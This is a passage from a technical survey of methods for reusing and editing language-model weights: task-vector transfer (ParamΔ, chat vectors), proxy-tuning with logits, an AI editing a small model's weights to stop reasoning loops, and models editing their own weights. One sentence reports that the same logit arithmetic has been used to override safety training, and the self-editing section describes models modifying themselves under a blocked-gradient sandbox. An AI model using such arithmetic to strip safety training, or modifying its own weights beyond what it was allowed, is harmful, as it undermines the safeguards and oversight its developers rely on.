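Routing each query to one of several whole models takes the most memory but little computation per token, apart from the router's. One wrong choice affects the entire answer. In their comparison with four models, Shi and colleagues tested this method by asking a general chat model to name the domain of each query. The system scored 41.5 in mathematics with an OLMo model as the router and 21.5 with a Llama model. The mathematics specialist alone scored 50.4, and the other three models averaged about 9. If misrouted questions also scored about 9, the OLMo router sent roughly 78% of the mathematics questions to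 the right specialist and the Llama router 30%. Averaged over all the tests, the two systems scored 40.8 and 40.0, well below FlexOlmo's 47.8.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues got a similar result with a router that chose one whole model for each query by comparing the query's words with each specialist's training text. On world-knowledge questions, it scored 26.5, while the Wikipedia specialist averaged 39.5 and the original Llama-2 scored 37.4. Over all the tests, it scored 43.1, compared with 47.9 for choosing experts token by token. It did better only on code, with 36.4 against 34.0.

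Choosing the wrong specialist can give much worse results because specialists can be very poor outside their domains. In Fanì and Ersoy's tests, the multilingual Llama specialist reached only 5.8% of the mathematics specialist's score on mathematics. Inside a mixture-of-experts model, a wrong choice of expert affects only one token in one layer, and later layers can partly correct for it.

Even a perfect router fails when a query needs two skills and no single specialist has both. On Sakana's Japanese mathematics problems, for example, a router that sent every problem to the best specialist would have scored 22 points below the merged model.

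LoRA adapters have the same limitation if each request gets only one. A server can switch adapters halfway through an answer, but this is slow because it generally can't reuse the intermediate results it stored under the previous adapter, as Kliukovkin points out. Song and Zheng describe a way around this called MoLE, which adds up the outputs of several adapters, weighted by a router. The server then has to run several adapters for the same request.

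Token-by-token routing can combine skills within one answer. In Branch-Train-MiX, the router sent tokens from grade-school mathematics problems mostly to the code expert and the original Llama-2, perhaps because these problems need common sense as well as arithmetic. On FlexOlmo's broad knowledge test, the combined model scored 59.9, compared with 57.7 for the best of the four separate models.

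## Reusing the difference between a tuned and an untuned model: ParamΔ and proxy-tuning

The adapters and experts in the previous section each belong to one base model. When a better base model appears, its users normally have to repeat post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. They could instead take the difference that post-training made and apply it to another model. ParamΔ does this with weights, by adding the task vector from an old base model to a new one. Proxy-tuning does it with the scores that models give to possible next tokens, so two small models can be used to adjust the output of a much larger one.

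### Moving old post-training to a new base model

ParamΔ comes from Meta, where Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, used the formula

new tuned weights = new base weights + (old tuned weights − old base weights)

If post-training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the new base model has 0.48 in that position, ParamΔ sets it to 0.51. The models need the same number of layers, the same matrix sizes and the same tokenizer.

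*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already used this formula to build Chinese chat models. The team continued the pre-training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Llama 2 Chat and Llama 2, which they called the chat vector. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. The model scored 7.03 with the chat vector, 6.13 when fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples instead, and 7.37 with both. On another team's Chinese Llama, fine-tuning alone scored 7.58 and the chat vector alone scored 7.07, while adding only half of the vector gave 4.61.

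Cao and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3 base model from Llama 3 Instruct and added the difference to the base model of the next release, Llama 3.1. The table compares the result with Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1. The average covers twelve tests.

| Model | Average | Instruction following | Competition mathematics | Tool use (API Bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion weights** | | | | |
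| Llama 3.1 base | – | 32.3 | 11.3 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 58.9 | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48.9 |
| ParamΔ | 59.9 | 72.3 | 28.9 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66.3 | 71.5 | 49.7 | 82.1 |
| **70 billion weights** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 base | – | 66.2 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 76.2 | 81.5 | 50.0 | 85.2 |
| ParamΔ | 75.9 | 83.9 | 49.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.1 | 87.7 | 66.2 | 90.0 |

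The addition clearly turns a base model into an assistant. Cao and colleagues emphasize that the larger ParamΔ model reaches about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance. But the old Llama 3 Instruct also reaches 95%, so keeping it would have lost nothing on these tests. At 8 billion weights, the ParamΔ model scored one point higher than the old Instruct model.

The ParamΔ paper also predicts each ParamΔ score by adding the old base model's gain from post-training to the new base model's score. Over more than 500 measurements for each model size, these predictions explain over 99% of the variation in the real scores, but some are far off. For the 70B model on API Bank, the prediction is 13.3 + (85.2 − 37.9) = 60.6, while the real score was 82.9, close to the old tuned model's 85.2.

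The tuned scores seem to depend more on the post-training than on which of the two base models receives it. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, because they moved differences in both directions between the 8B models. Adding Llama 3.1's difference to the Llama 3 base model produced a score of 44.7 in competition mathematics, compared with 28.8 for Llama 3 Instruct. Adding Llama 3's difference to the Llama 3.1 base model produced only 29.9.

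The method is more useful for specialized training that nobody has repeated on the new release. Cao and colleagues took the difference from a medical Llama 3 model and added it to Llama 3.1. The average score on six medical tests fell from 93.0 for the original medical model to 89.8 for the new one, still well above Llama 3 Instruct's 77.5, while the instruction-following score rose from 52.3 to 75.4. Adding half of the medical difference and half of the difference from Llama 3.1's own post-training raised instruction following further, to 82.3, but lowered the medical average to 84.1.

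Lin and colleagues did the same for three languages, starting from instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning on Turkish had raised Llama 3 Instruct's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 30.8 to 43.2. Adding the difference from that fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its score from 27.7, little better than guessing, also to 43.2. The Malagasy difference raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's Malagasy score from 27.6 to 32.3. The Sinhala difference lowered its Sinhala score from 33.0 to 32.3, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the Llama 3 model fine-tuned on it.

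### How much the base model can change

Llama 3 and 3.1 are closely related, so Lin and colleagues tested more distant versions using checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. The model's pre-training had a long first stage on web text and a short second stage with more mathematics and science. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. The table gives scores on grade-school mathematics, with a column for each checkpoint that received a difference.

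| Source of the difference | End of stage one | Middle of stage two | End of stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Middle of stage one | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of stage one | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Middle of stage two | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| End of stage two | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Within the second stage, a transferred difference worked about as well as direct fine-tuning, but adding the difference from the middle of the first stage to the final checkpoint cut its score from 65.5 to 17.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two base models lie in one connected low-loss region, which also favors merging.

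Even a harmful transfer can be a good starting point for more training. After another round of fine-tuning, the model that had fallen to 17.3 reached 78.7, compared with 75.5 for direct fine-tuning. The comparison gives transfer an advantage, though, because the transferred weight difference already contains one round of training on the same examples.

The direction of the transfer also matters. The difference from the end of stage one helped both later checkpoints, but the differences from stage two did not help the earlier one. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry for diffusion language models, after a much bigger change to the base model. These models start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in a flexible order. Developers often make them by retraining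 an ordinary language model, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens.

Dream-7B is a diffusion model made from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-tuned and base versions to Dream raised its score on competition mathematics from 20.8 to 40.2, slightly above the 38.4 of Dream's own instruction-tuned version. Mixing the two kinds of post-training gave 45.0. Adding the corresponding difference from Dream to the Qwen base model lowered that model's score on grade-school mathematics from 62.5 to 56.0. Qin and colleagues suggest that a converted model keeps much of what the original's post-training relied on, but the original lacks what the conversion added.

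Long reasoning transferred poorly. Adding the difference from Qwen3-8B's post-training raised a diffusion model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 5.8 to 21.2, but the model scored 71.7 with its own post-training. Differences from continued pre-training on mathematics or code didn't transfer effectively. They were 70 to 82 times as large as the post-training differences, which is consistent with the trouble that large changes cause in merging.

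*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) provides a milder test, using compressed models. It distills students made from variants of Qwen3-4B, then adds the change that distillation made in one variant's student to the other variants' students. The change from the "thinking" variant worked as well as distilling each student separately, while the change from the instruction-tuned variant did slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks.

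Adapters can fail even after a modest update. *Heirloom* (2026) studies how to keep a phone's personal adapter when its base model changes. Starting from the old adapter's weights gave worse results than starting from the phone maker's standard adapter, by 1.0 points when retraining on the user's labeled data and by 5.1 points with the paper's own method, which trains a new adapter to imitate the old model's outputs. Without the copied weights, imitation on stored inputs came within about a point of the old personal model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) attributes such failures to updates that move knowledge to other places in the feed-forward layers. Its method randomly switches off parts of these layers while training the adapter, so that the adapter relies less on any one part.

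When two base models are trained separately from the start, their neurons are in different orders, so *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the weight difference to match the new model before adding it. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) also deals with base models that share an architecture but were trained from different starting points.

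### Steering a large model with two small ones

Proxy-tuning avoids the problem of matching weights by working on outputs. A language model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, change the scores before this step:

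steered scores = large model's scores + (small tuned model's scores − small untuned model's scores)

Suppose a user asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, and the answer so far is "The gum". The large untuned model is most likely to continue with the myth that gum stays in the stomach for years.

| | stays | passes | sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model's score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
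| Large untuned model's probability | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Small tuned model's score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Small untuned model's score | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Steered score | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Steered probability | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The softmax gives "passes" a probability of e³ / (e² + e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / 30.2, or 67%, compared with 45% from the small tuned model alone. After the steered model generates a word, all three models take it as input, and the calculation repeats for the next word.

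Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version to steer Llama 2 70B. This closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's 70B chat model, averaged over five measures. It closed only 53% of the gap on grade-school arithmetic problems, where the base model scored 9.6, the steered model 32.0 and the chat model 51.8. The steered model gave truthful and informative answers to misleading questions more often than the chat model did, 85.1% of the time against 79.6%.

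The large model can also add little or nothing to what the small tuned model achieves alone. With a 7B code model as the tuned partner, the steered 70B model solved 70.7% of one set of programming problems, while the code model alone solved 68.9%. On another set, the steered model did worse than the code model, solving 50.6% compared with 53.6%. Directly tuned 70B models solved 89.2% of the first set and 67.6% of the second.

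### Proxy-tuning for reasoning

The Llama 2 models are long outdated, but Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later applied the same formula to reasoning in *RAST*. They first checked how much reinforcement learning changes a model by giving Qwen2.5-32B solutions written by its reinforcement-learning version, one token at a time. The base model's first choice for the next token matched the solution about 95% of the time. Where they differed, the solution often used a word that begins a check or a new approach, which a smaller model might also learn to use at the right moments.

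Steering Qwen2.5-32B with a pair of 14B models recovered 84.8% of the gain from training it directly, averaged over six mathematics tests. A 7B pair recovered 63.4%. The shortfall was larger on the hardest test, the 2024 AIME problems, where the base model scored 3.3, steering with the 14B pair raised the score to 18.3, and direct training raised it to 27.6.

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered the same 32B model with a much smaller pair, with 1.5 billion weights per model. The tuned one had learned from a stronger model to write long solutions. Over six tests of mathematics, science and code, the large model averaged 42.5 with steering, compared with 35.0 alone and 33.1 for the small tuned model. Steering made the large model go back and correct its own steps, although it sometimes found contradictions that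 weren't there or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

But ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gave a 32B model an average of 51.7, and a version trained on 800,000 examples reached 60.2. Collecting 1,000 examples is hardly an obstacle for a developer who can train the large model at all. Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model to correct the large one's mistakes, but this raised the steered model's average only to 43.5.

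*ProxyThinker* (2025) extends the approach to models that reason about images.

### Paying once or paying for every token

ParamΔ takes almost no compute. For a 70B model stored at two bytes per weight, a computer reads three 140 GB models and writes a fourth, which takes less than five minutes at the disk speed assumed earlier. The result has the same size and speed as any other 70B model but, like a merged model, still needs testing.

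Proxy-tuning adds computation to every token. A 70B model with two 7B partners uses 84 billion weights per token instead of 70 billion, or 1.2 times the computation, and the weights take up 168 GB instead of 140 GB. The measured slowdown was larger, about 1.5 times, because Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another. With a 13B model and the same partners, the slowdown was about 2.4 times. Zhang and colleagues' tiny pair added only a tenth to the computation but cut the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Running the models in parallel on separate processors removes most of the delay but uses more hardware.

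A larger pair of tuned and untuned models steers the main model better but needs more computation. In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, the 7B pair raises the computation per token to about 1.4 times that of the 32B model alone, and the 14B pair raises it to about 1.9 times.

Whether proxy-tuning takes less compute than fine-tuning the large model depends on how much text the model generates. By the rule of thumb used earlier, fine-tuning takes 420 billion operations per training token for a 70B model and 42 billion for a 7B model, so proxy-tuning saves 378 billion. But it adds 28 billion operations to every token the steered model generates, which cancels the saving after about 13.5 generated tokens per training token. With 100 million training tokens, that happens after 1.35 billion generated tokens, or 1.35 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A busy service would generate that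 much text quickly, but a researcher testing an idea might never do so.

Proxy-tuning can still make sense when a developer lacks the memory to train the large model. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that their method needs up to 50% less graphics memory than applying reinforcement learning to the large model, even when training the small model is counted.

### Vocabularies, hidden scores and missing knowledge

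Proxy-tuning can combine models with different architectures, but the basic formula requires a shared vocabulary because it adds the scores token by token. Zhang and colleagues matched tokens by spelling, as FuseLLM did, and used their small Qwen pair to steer models from three other families. All three improved on competition mathematics, one by 25.9 points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts every model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit they all share, so tokens don't have to be matched. This let a pair of OLMo 2 models with one billion weights steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

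An outside user also needs to see the large model's scores. OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 showed only the five most likely tokens and didn't let users continue a partly written answer. Liu and colleagues could therefore steer only the choice among A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions about recent news, which raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Zhang and colleagues mention that others have used the same arithmetic to override safety training, which gives companies a reason to hide the scores. ParamΔ requires even more access because it needs all the weights.

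Neither method can add knowledge that is missing from all of its models. In proxy-tuning, if the small tuned and untuned models give the same scores as each other to the possible answers to a factual question, their difference is zero and the large model's answer stands, even if it is wrong. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the new knowledge came from the small tuned model, which Liu and colleagues had trained on articles they retrieved for the test questions.

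With ParamΔ, the knowledge can come from the new base model instead. Cao and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 on an invented biography of "Dr. Fantasy", then added the existing post-training difference. The resulting models correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him, while the Llama 3.1 Instruct models answered none. The 8B model lost some of its other skills. Its score on one test of tool use fell from 67.9 to 56.5, even though its extra training covered only one short document.

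## Editing a few weights directly: the Qwen3.5-0.8B experiment

ParamΔ and proxy-tuning reuse a change that somebody has already trained. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tried having a language model work out a useful change without any training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

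Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tends to get stuck repeating phrases such as "wait, let me verify" until it reaches the token limit. Qwen mentions this problem in its description of the model. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0% before the edit to 33.1% after it.

### How the edit works

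The signal that passes from layer to layer in this model is a list of 1,024 numbers. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has 1,024 output weights, which it multiplies by its current activity and adds to the signal. Astra looked for a direction in this signal associated with repetition. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and compared the signals they produced. It then changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19 in the model's numbering, a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

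Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out the formula from the published weights. If W holds the output weights of the 64 neurons and u is the repetition direction, with length 1, then

new W = W − 6 · u · (uᵀW)

The term uᵀW is the amount each neuron writes along u. Subtracting this component once would remove it, while subtracting it six times reverses it and makes it five times as large. For example, if the signal had two numbers and u were (1, 0), a neuron with output weights (3, 4) would end up with (3 − 18, 4) = (−15, 4).

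Computing this takes about half a million operations, less than a thousandth of what the model needs to produce one token.

### What the model gained

Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, lists the results from the MIT team's documentation. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
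| IFEval (instruction following) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

Takehi and colleagues write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out", and the figures fit this. The share of answers that ended before the limit rose by 60 percentage points and accuracy by 40, so roughly two out of three additional finished answers were correct. This would also explain the gain in instruction following, since an endless loop ruins any kind of answer. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

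The unedited model also does much better with thinking mode off, its default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent rerun in which it scored 44–52% on MATH-500 this way. A user could therefore have had most of the improvement by turning thinking off. Syed measured 41.0% for the original model with thinking off and 37.2% for Astra's version, so there is no sign that the edit added mathematical knowledge.

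### The objections of Honnibal and Goedecke

The MIT post presents the Qwen edit alongside experiments on much smaller networks. In some of these, Astra saw only the raw weights, as text, and correctly named the game that a network had been trained to play. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls this combination misleading because readers will assume that Astra used one technique for both. Astra read raw weights in only three experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal argues that a single technique that worked in both settings would imply a deep capability, but that two separate techniques do not. He thinks the Qwen result shows that Astra can devise and carry out the work of a human machine-learning engineer, and that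 models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it.

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) disputes the post's claim that these abilities go well past what one would expect from humans. To fix a looping model, Goedecke would write some texts that loop and some that don't, compare the internal signals, find the weights that contribute most to the difference and trim them. Astra did much the same. Goedecke compares the edit to a language model changing a compiled program directly. He considers that impressive, but says the best way to change a program is still to edit its source code, and the equivalent for a neural network is ordinary training.

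The loops start much earlier than Goedecke says. He writes that they set in after 32,000 tokens and that the original model solved every problem it could finish before then, but when Syed set the limit at 4,096 tokens, only one or two of 500 answers had finished their reasoning. A commenter on the site Hacker News complained that Goedecke wasn't impressed enough. Goedecke replied that he was very impressed, but that the result changed his expectations little, given the mathematics that current models can already do.

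Neither critic disputes that the edit works, and Syed's own run of the edited model gave a similar score. They object to the words "natively read & write" in the post's title, and for the Qwen experiment their objections seem right. Astra even had a hint about the diagnosis, because its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem, as Wang and colleagues note.

### The edit as activation steering

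Goedecke's recipe comes from activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a direction v to the model's internal signal h while it runs:

steered h = h + α · v

Researchers usually find v by averaging the signal over texts that show some behavior and subtracting the average over texts that don't. The number α sets how strongly v is applied.

Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is a special case of this. If a is the activity of the 64 edited neurons in a layer, they used to add Wa to the signal. They now add

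Wa − 6s · u, where s = uᵀWa

The edit pushes along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on s, the amount these neurons are currently writing along that direction. This makes it slightly better targeted than a constant push. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* recorded four loops in which the push was about two to four times as strong inside the loop as in the rest of the answer.

Treating the edit as steering also helped Wang and colleagues improve it. They kept Astra's direction and trained a second vector to set the steering strength, which made the edit more effective. They also found that Astra's short artificial texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Using those texts may be the most original part of Astra's work.

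### Fifteen hours or nine minutes

Astra's attempt took 158 turns of conversation, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service outage. It used all 50 of its requests to run the model, each of which could cover hundreds of examples. Such attempts do not always succeed. The MIT team made one attempt for each budget, and according to Maier the attempt with 25 requests reached only 14.1% on MATH-500. That attempt did worse on instruction following than the one with 10 requests.

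Syed tested what the MIT post had not, ordinary training of equally few weights. He had Qwen3.5-0.8B solve practice problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers and rewrote them as short thinking texts. He then trained only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%, and training 139,750 raised it to 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. Generating the full set of examples took about an hour more, but 50 examples were enough.

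Training 1,398 weights chosen at random had almost no effect (16.3%), but training 139,750 random ones worked nearly as well as training the chosen ones (43.4%). Editing 0.016% of the weights is therefore less targeted than it sounds, because with that many to adjust, gradient training can stop the loops from almost anywhere in the network.

Syed's smaller edits were also steering vectors. Training changed mostly the output weights of a few internal channels whose values hardly vary from token to token. If a channel is always close to 2.2, raising one of its output weights by 0.1 adds about 0.22 to the signal at every token. Many networks have bias terms for adding constants, but the linear layers of Qwen3.5 have none, so training added them through these channels instead. Syed confirmed this for an edit limited to four such channels by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model at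 run time. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the edited weights and 11.5% with neither.

### Adding the two edits together

Because both edits are weight differences from the same model, Syed could combine them by task arithmetic. The table gives his MATH-500 results with the MIT team's settings. An answer counts only if it is finished and correct.

| Edit | Correct | Hit the limit | Average tokens |
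|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 139,750 weights | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| Syed's at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's plus Syed's | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
| Astra's plus Syed's at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Astra's edit scores best only when the token limit is high. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scores 6.7%, while Syed's edit of 1,398 weights scores 39.5%. At full strength, Syed's larger edit makes the combined model stop too early, and half of its answers are shorter than about 1,070 tokens. With the edit at half strength, the model keeps much of its long reasoning and usually finishes it.

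The two edits have only 58 weight positions in common, so specialists' changes can conflict in their effects even when they hardly touch the same weights. Methods such as TIES can't detect such conflicts. The 62.2% is slightly inflated because Syed chose the best of three strengths on the test problems, but quarter strength also gave 59.8%. Both scores are above every reported result with thinking off, so this model does seem to benefit from long reasoning once it can finish.

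### Steering with two opposed fine-tunes

A steering direction can also come from weights. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behavior and another towards its opposite, then use the difference:

new weights = original weights + λ · (weights trained towards − weights trained against)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and becomes 1.3 in a copy trained to flatter the user and 1.1 in a copy trained to be frank. Both runs raised it, perhaps because they shared a format and subject matter. Subtracting the frank copy's weight from the flattering copy's cancels the shared increase and leaves 0.2 for flattery. With λ = −1, the new weight is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

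ParamΔ, in contrast, transfers all the changes made by post-training. Fierro and Roger report that their method often carried over to new situations better than activation steering before it began to harm general ability. Their method requires two short training runs, but the model then runs at its normal speed.

### Changing a stored fact

Knowledge editing aims at a single fact, such as who holds an office. It treats a feed-forward layer's output matrix W as a lookup table. The activity k of the neurons when the model reads the subject is the key, and Wk is the stored answer. If k has length 1, the smallest change that makes the key return a new answer v is

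new W = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀ

Let W be (2, 1), so that the key (1, 0) returns 2. Changing this answer to 5 gives W = (5, 1). A second fact, with the key (0.6, 0.8), also returned 2 before this edit but now returns 3.8. Restoring the second answer to 2 with the same formula gives W = (3.92, −0.44), which changes the first answer from 5 to 3.92.

Practical methods reduce this damage. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), adjusts the change to disturb commonly used keys as little as possible. But keys still overlap, and errors build up. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited facts one after another in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly.

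Astra's edit has a similar mathematical form but acts on the neurons' output regardless of subject, so one edit can affect every kind of answer. This is useful against loops, but side effects could also appear anywhere.

### Models that edit themselves

Astra edited a much weaker model, whereas *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights editing themselves. (This is a different group from the Fan and colleagues who resized models to merge them.) In each session, the model sees its graded answers to practice math problems. It can read and replace its weights through Python and run itself up to 20 times, but the software blocks gradients. It can also request a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds.

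In one session, the 27B model compared its internal signals on 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. It removed 5% of the difference from what layer 8 writes. This is Astra's formula with 0.05 in place of 6, and the researchers had supplied a function for it. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Later sessions tested the edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight such sessions. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It added 0.5 to a constant that affects how quickly the model's linear-attention layers forget earlier text. Fewer answers ran out of tokens, so at least part of the gain again came from finishing more answers.

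Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. They present the rise over the sessions as a model that keeps getting better, but the process is closer to making eight attempts and keeping the best. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which edits do accumulate. Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights, so each edit that passes the loop's checks also changes the model that proposes the next one.

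The smaller models in the study by Fan and colleagues all failed. Most of the 2B model's code didn't run, and it made no edit. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. The 4B model's edits cut its score from over 40% to zero, and it withdrew them at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test couldn't show a drop.

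The 27B model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The undamaged model did the reasoning and found a weight in that matrix 1,397 times the typical size. It capped the extreme weights there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the extra changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model missed this because its tests compared the repaired copy with the broken one and not with a narrower repair.

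### Testing for side effects

The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor, and the edited model needs no extra computation per answer. Checking the result takes much more work than writing the edit. For the main test, each version of the 27B model wrote eight answers to each of 490 problems, or 3,920 answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Syed's MATH-500 test of Astra's edit, with two answers per problem, used about 22 million tokens.

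Those tests cover only mathematics. Syed also tested his larger edit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With thinking off, the score fell from 34.1% to 29.3%, a loss of eight problems, which could easily be chance. Confirming or ruling out a drop of that size would take at least several hundred problems. Every other ability the developer cares about needs its own test.
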